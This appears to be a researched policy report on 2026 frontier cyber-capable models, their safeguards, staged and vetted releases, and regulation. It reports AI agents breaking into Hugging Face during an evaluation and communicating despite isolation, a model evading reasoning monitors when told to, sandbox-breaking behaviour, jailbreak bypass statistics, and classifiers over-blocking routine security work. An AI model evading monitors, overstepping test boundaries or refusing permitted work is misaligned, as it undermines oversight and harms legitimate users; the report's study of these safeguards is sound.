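On 7 August 2026, while preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the company's highest threshold. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to rate a model Critical. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

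Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took over the computer running it.

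Outside testing also showed a large gain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on the company's hard challenges rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", even though Astra is classified as Critical.

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it requires such safeguards during development too. The 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It held back some larger training runs for longer and continued smaller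 ones under stricter controls. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this was the halt the framework described, because OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough.

The public version of GPT-6 Astra would review code for security flaws at launch but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating as GPT-6 Astra, and also sells that model to the public with cyber safeguards.

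The published evidence for the safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915²⁰). The real chance is probably lower, because the tests covered only the model's own refusals and the product also has classifiers and account monitoring.

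OpenAI also placed tempting but forbidden targets in a simulated test environment. Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after launch, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, and that it controlled that reasoning better than Sol did.

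### Testing with safeguards off and on

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected customers, became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models compromised this network without human help in every completed run.

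EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. Sol failed every time. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

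Three conditions limit how far these results apply to a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that its ranges have also lacked features of well-defended networks, such as penalties for setting off alerts. A real intruder who works for five hours may be detected within the first hour. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still strong evidence of a high success rate under the test's conditions. If the true rate had been below about 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would have been less than 5%.

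Testers switch safeguards off to measure the model's own capabilities. With safeguards on, a failed attack could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that a classifier blocked the request. A jailbreak, a theft of the weights or a trusted-access program can each give someone the model without its full protection, so a threshold has to reflect what that person could do. Customers use the deployed system, however, and only tests with safeguards on show how often an attacker can get help from it.

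Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and the safeguards stop 99% of them, so 100 get through. If the model can complete an attack 1% of the time, about one of those attempts succeeds, but if it can do so 90% of the time, about 90 succeed. A developer that tested only the safeguards would report 99% in both cases, and one that tested only the model wouldn't know how many attempts got through. The UK institute has tested both before. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, which included cyber ranges and an assessment of the model's safeguards.

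### Rules from outside the company

In the United States, the federal government mostly relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for review of models before release, but developers can decline to take part. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is also voluntary, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

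Three states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by its release. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

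New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it applies to large developers with the same level of revenue and requires them to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

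California's law makes it an offense for a large developer to break its own published framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for such laws, so a state can't necessarily enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year in sales.

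The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with AI Act duties that took effect that August. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers that sign this chapter agree to maintain a safety framework and to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model and its risks before putting it on the market.

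They also agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

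## Limited release to selected customers

The European Commission can now order the recall of a model, but this works only while the developer controls the computers that run it. How much control the developer keeps depends on how it releases the model. Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

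| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still take back | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and agents | All use of the model | Damage already done, or a stolen copy |
| Named partners | Organizations that the developer picks | Each partner's access | What partners have learned from the model |
| Vetted applicants | People and organizations that pass a check | Single accounts or single permissions | The same, for many more users |
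| General access | Any customer | Particular abilities or the whole service | Past answers, including any that rivals used for training |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing | Every copy |

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence or safeguards improve. The developer can stop or go back at any stage until it publishes the weights. Going back gets harder as access widens, because customers build products and working habits around the model.

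Many customers also prefer open weights mainly because they are permanent. A company that has downloaded a model can adapt it, keep its data in-house and go on using it whatever the developer or a government later decides. When US export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, customers had to wait for the Commerce Department's permission (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). No one could have switched off a downloaded model in the same way, even if it had been dangerous.

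Staged release first drew wide attention in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive material, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because people could download each version, OpenAI couldn't withdraw it after release. Two Brown University researchers published their own replication of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

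In recent limited releases, the developer offers its strongest model from the start, keeps the weights on its own or a cloud provider's computers, and limits who may use it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

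Anthropic's testers were most alarmed by Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, which is a separate skill from finding them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes the results of an experiment with flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

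Anthropic gave the model to a group it called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were Apple; Cisco; the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws and fix any they found before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and a public report within 90 days.

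In early June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. Most of them provide critical infrastructure such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were based in more than 15 countries and each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

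*Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, reports that at least one group had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Suppliers and contractors may hold logins too, so a list of approved customers may not cover everyone who can reach the model. The risk also grows with the number of organizations given access. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organizations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 87% with 200.

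Anthropic also changed its mind quickly about general release. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. By the middle of the month it had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with classifiers for risky requests, ending the defenders' exclusive access to such models after about two months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as saying the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of testing that had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of requests.

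### Whether the delay bought time for defense

Finding flaws early helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. People must confirm that a reported flaw is real, tell the software's maintainers, write a patch and get users to install it. Until then, any attacker who also finds the flaw can exploit it.

The evidence is best for companies that repair their own products. Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

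Later totals are larger but less informative. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. The figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and fewer than half of the respondents disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

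Outsiders can follow progress on open-source software more closely because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports. By 22 May, the company had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

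Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason should have mattered less as time passed, but fixes still lagged far behind findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. Garrity's VulnCheck report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 2 November, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months.

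Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, based on VulnCheck's figures. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, VulnCheck counted 217 fixes and 4,866 flaws that maintainers knew about but had not marked as fixed. Dividing the 217 fixes by the full count of 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6%, which is unfair to the maintainers because they can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

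Most of the other findings were still awaiting human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October. The company now offers maintainers a free scanner and lets them sort the results themselves, which shifts the reviewing to people who have even less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 25 of them, rejecting 19 and finding the other six real but minor. Human reviewers had filtered the earlier reports but not these, which helps explain why their accuracy was so much lower than the 94.2% that Anthropic claims for its findings.

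EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a newer and better count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%. Some of the 412 fixes added since 2 November were probably made earlier, since Anthropic updates its ledger in occasional batches. VulnCheck had also traced 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic when the ledger showed only 217 fixes. Even if maintainers made all 412 fixes in the four weeks after 2 November, they would need about ten more months at that pace to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws.

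VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and it treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Attackers may also have exploited so few because patches arrived in time or because they had easier targets. Todd reports that attackers exploit flaws found by AI at roughly the same rate as other flaws, so the number is weak evidence about Glasswing in particular.

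Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out in Anthropic's defense that the ledger leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The delay therefore probably gave large software companies useful time, although they have published too little to show how much. It helped volunteer projects much less, because they lacked more than the means to find flaws. Anthropic's spending reflected the same imbalance, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to the groups that support maintainers. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." In January 2027 it plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of the usual 90, before it publishes serious flaws. This may speed up repairs in well-staffed projects, but it will expose those that can't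 keep up.

### How vetted users get access

A partner list works for 50 organizations but not for the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic thinks will need these abilities. Trusted access programs are meant to serve this larger group. Users apply, the developer checks who they are and what they do, and successful applicants get a model with some safeguards removed.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company merged Glasswing into its program for security professionals on 6 October. The program now has three tiers, each of which includes Claude Mythos 5.1.

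| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic unlocks | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | Incident response, taking malware apart, confirming that flaws are real | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | Authorized attacks on a client's systems as well, though not ransomware or physical damage | A few weeks |
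| Specialized Access | Verified organizations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight software or interbank transfers | The most, with the fewest blocks | Jointly with the US government |

Anthropic says applicants give details about themselves and their organization, describe their security work, and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Part of the check relies on the applicant's word. Customers who only want to review their own code or patch known flaws don't need to apply. Under the program's earlier rules, Anthropic kept some uses blocked even for approved users. Cycode, a security company that joined the program, says these included ransomware development and mass data theft.

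Todd reports Anthropic's tests of the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack tasks. In the generally available model, safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without safeguards. Red Team customers therefore have practically the full model for this kind of work. Protection depends on Anthropic having approved the right people, those people securing their accounts, and someone noticing misuse.

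Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a notice sent to a successful applicant in September, limits the approval to the uses in the application and to one account for one organization. The customer remains subject to monitoring, and Anthropic may revoke or narrow the changes to its safeguards. Customers must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though the company has promised an alternative that keeps the data under the customer's control. Customers can narrow access further by choosing the workspaces, or separate project areas, where the approval takes effect, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. A bank, for example, could give access only to its security testers.

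OpenAI began a parallel program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only group. Identity checks let OpenAI admit many people quickly, but they provide less information about a user's intentions than a review of the planned work.

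Both companies have built similar programs for biology, where strict blocking can make a model nearly useless to legitimate researchers, as LatchBio found with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. OpenAI asks biology applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organization's mission. A university virology laboratory can meet those conditions fairly easily, but an independent researcher with equally good intentions has no institution to vouch for the work.

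Vetting is also harder to judge in biology than in cybersecurity. A security tester can often show written permission from the owner of the target system, but biological research has no equivalent owner who could give permission. A company can patch a software flaw after someone has misused it, which is not possible with a pathogen.

### When the government chose the customers

In June 2026, OpenAI restricted access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the Trump administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). At first, only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use the model.

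OpenAI had assessed Sol as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and concluded that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it objected to the government's role, saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". It called the restriction temporary and expected to offer the model more broadly within weeks.

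Such reviews were voluntary under the June executive order, which officials had not yet fully put into practice. However, a company negotiating with the government over a product launch may not feel free to refuse a review, particularly two weeks after the government forced a rival's models offline. Governments do have a reason to be involved, since they know about threats developers can't see. But OpenAI did not name the approved customers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were the organizations with the most to defend.

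### Risks that remain behind closed doors

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, which makes internal use a major source of both benefits and risks. An internal model may write the company's code, run its experiments and handle confidential data. Thieves may also steal the model's weights, whether or not the developer has any customers.

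In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. The agents seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. No customer had asked for any of this, so vetting customers could not have prevented it. The controls on the test itself failed, including the limits on which computers the agents could reach and staff's ability to notice quickly what the agents were doing.

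*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Existing rules cover closed-door uses poorly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the US and EU rules in place in 2025 and found that unclear definitions could leave internal systems uncovered. Checking compliance only once leaves another gap, because a developer can keep changing a model it uses internally.

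In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes forbidding developers to use unreleased models for their own research. He cites METR data showing that the models available to Anthropic employees stayed ahead of the public ones for most of February to September 2026. Brinton argues that this lag hides progress from the public and intensifies the race between developers. His rule would be simple to state, and it would let outsiders examine the models that are speeding up AI research. But it would also reward early release, which could give more people access to dangerous abilities, and developers would need some exception for testing models before release. Reporting duties and outside inspection of internal use would address the secrecy without encouraging early release.

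### Rivals, large firms and publicity

Even a well-enforced restriction works only until someone else builds a comparable model. Just Security argues that holding back Mythos "only buys time", because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading US models within months, in part by training their own on the US models' answers. In early June, Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and possibly to release them without safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only three months later, and it has since beaten a harder test network than Mythos Preview did.

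OpenAI sells Astra with safeguards, so the worse half of Anthropic's forecast doesn't follow from that release. The more important deadline for defenders is the day a model of this strength can be downloaded, because nobody can restrict it after that. A few months' delay is worthwhile if defenders use it, and judging by the patch counts, large companies seem to have used it much better than volunteers.

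Just Security warns that schools, hospitals and utilities with little money can't defend themselves as well as Glasswing's members, and may end up moving their systems to a few large companies with early access. European allies had little access at first and questioned why a private US company was making decisions that affected their security. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that an ability held by only 200 organizations "barely moves the needle for the industry."

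Anthropic answers that everyone who uses a piece of software benefits when its maker fixes it. A hospital can get a safer operating system without using Mythos itself. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of common software, but their fixes don't cover a hospital's own network settings or old equipment that no longer gets patches. Defense Access is a partial remedy because regional hospitals and municipal utilities can now apply, but they still need staff who can act on what the model finds.

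Limiting a release can also generate publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move". He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let others check. Willison agrees that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thinks the caution was justified in this case. He looked up the OpenBSD patch and found that the code around it was indeed 27 years old. He also quotes maintainers of Linux and curl, who had noticed that AI-written security reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good.

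Those maintainers were describing AI tools in general, which fits Schneier's view that Mythos was not unique at finding flaws. Its ability to exploit flaws was always a stronger reason to restrict it. The Firefox experiment showed a large jump in that ability, and the UK's AI Security Institute independently found that Mythos Preview could complete whole simulated attacks. Anthropic benefited from the attention, which doesn't mean the danger was invented but does give buyers a reason to discount any count of flaws found that is reported without the number fixed.

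## Blocking some capabilities in a model open to everyone

A partner list keeps all of a model's abilities, including the harmless ones, from everyone who isn't on it. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to hold back only the dangerous abilities by releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public with several fields of work blocked. Project Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but no blocks on cybersecurity.

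### From request to fallback

Fable 5's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products, the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model), and the development of leading AI models.

Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. A classifier flags the request and stops Fable 5 from answering. Instead of refusing, the app sends the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Here the fallback is to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names Opus 4.8. Users with harmless questions usually still get a good answer, while those with a harmful purpose get only what they could already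 have gotten by asking Opus 4.8 directly. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may block the request.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page covering Fable 5 and its successors, explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so users can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. If an accountant asks for a summary of a week's email and one message contains a security bulletin, the conversation might switch from Fable to Opus and stay there until the user switches back. Switching back may not work because the flagged text is still in the conversation, but editing the earlier message often helps. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked without a fallback to another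 model.

Companies that build products on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise a blocked request returns status code 200, the web's usual signal for success, along with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only the status code could show customers an empty or unfinished reply.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". In cybersecurity, the company wants to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding flaws that either a defender or an attacker could use. The safety margin adds requests that are probably harmless but resemble the ambiguous ones. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

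A wide margin means that a harmful request can look somewhat safer than it is and still trigger the classifier. It also reduces the damage from some jailbreaks, because an attacker who can fool the classifier only slightly will get answers only to requests in the margin, which were unlikely to cause harm anyway. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it works only on these requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks one specific dangerous behavior.

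Classifiers that block harmful requests also wrongly flag harmless ones from ordinary users, who far outnumber attackers. For example, if 100 out of a million requests were harmful, a classifier that caught 99% of those but wrongly flagged 4% of the rest would flag 99 harmful requests and about 40,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 39,996 | 40,095 |
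| Let through | 1 | 959,904 | 959,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 40,100 requests, and only about one in 405 of them is harmful. On that evidence, a developer can reasonably have a weaker model answer each flagged request, but it could hardly ban every user who sent one.

The developer could also narrow the margin so that the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless requests. About 30,000 more harmless requests would then reach the stronger model. But if the classifier then caught only 95% of harmful requests, four more of those would get through too. That would be a good trade if the harmful requests were for rude poems, but probably not if they were for help with a biological weapon.

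Even if a classifier misses only 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the chance may be higher, if the attacker learns from each failure, or lower, if the classifier catches every version of the same request.

Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to identify. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker who sends only harmful requests, and the classifier's error rates stay the same. The chance that a user is an attacker is about 1 in 405 after one flag, 1 in 17 after two in a row, and 60% after three, because each flag multiplies the odds by 99/4, or nearly 25. This reasoning fails for people whose jobs are in a blocked field. A hospital's security analyst could trigger the classifier repeatedly, which is one reason Anthropic has verification programs for such users.

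### What the launch figures leave out

Anthropic's best-known figure is that fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this is only an upper limit on the rate of mistaken blocks. The figure is also an average over all users. If security staff and biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and had a fallback in every one, the overall figure could still be below 5%. It also counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with fifty.

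Testers in an outside bug bounty spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If each hour were an independent attempt, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A popular product could attract that much effort in a day. The result also doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks, and within days of the launch Amazon researchers reported a bypass that Anthropic classed as minor.

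The UK's AI Security Institute got further in less time. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. This doesn't show that the institute would have succeeded, or how long it would have needed. But it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 1,000 hours of testing, because a small number of skilled testers may find what a larger group misses. Anthropic still released the model, arguing that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale, which depends on good monitoring as well as good classifiers. On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

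Other launch tests also had favorable results, under conditions easier than a determined attack:

- With Fable 5 set to block requests without a fallback, the classifiers kept it from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. The testers didn't try to evade the safeguards.
- An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful cyber requests, even when testers used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Each test was a single message, so it didn't cover attackers who spread a request over a conversation or invent a new technique.
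- Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a task and could start again when blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks.

### What customers in a blocked field receive

Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 for customers who rarely trigger a classifier. Where the classifiers do trigger, its scores are similar to those of Opus 4.8, according to the system card. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, so a security company that chose Fable 5 because of Mythos 5's scores would get much weaker performance than it expected.

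Anthropic's benchmark table for the next version, Fable 5.1, is more useful to buyers because the company ran the tests with the safeguards on. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two have the same weights, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap. When the safeguards intervened in a task on OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for it, but on the other benchmarks an Opus model finished the task and could still earn points.

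Independent rankings can include the fallback too. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 and ranked it first on its general index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. That score describes the deployed system, but only for the index's mix of tasks. For example, a company might find that Fable completes 80% of its tasks when allowed to answer, and Opus completes 60%. If blocks send 5% of the tasks to Opus, the company's overall success rate is 79%. If the company does mostly security work and blocks send 70% of the tasks to Opus, the rate is 66%.

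Blocks also affect what users pay. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens for input and $50 for output, twice the price of Opus. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives lower prices of $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic charges the Opus rate for a fallback answer. In biology, distillation and AI development, it also charges for requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, so a biologist can pay for both the blocked request and the Opus answer. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in these categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

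Some customers can use the stronger model through a narrower product. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security without joining the verification program. Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. A company that only wants to check its own software may not need broader access to the model.

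### Complaints from users

Security staff said that Fable 5 blocked ordinary defensive work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade magazine CSO that his routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics had gone to Opus 4.8 instead. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, reports that researchers had the same problem with tasks as simple as analyzing code. Programmers outside security had more trouble from July, when Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

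The technology news site Silicon Canals reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus when a user asked what a prion is. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as BSE. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

These individual cases from the first days don't show how often such mistakes happened, but they fit what Anthropic said it was doing. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, an Anthropic executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that the safeguards might redirect some legitimate security and scientific work.

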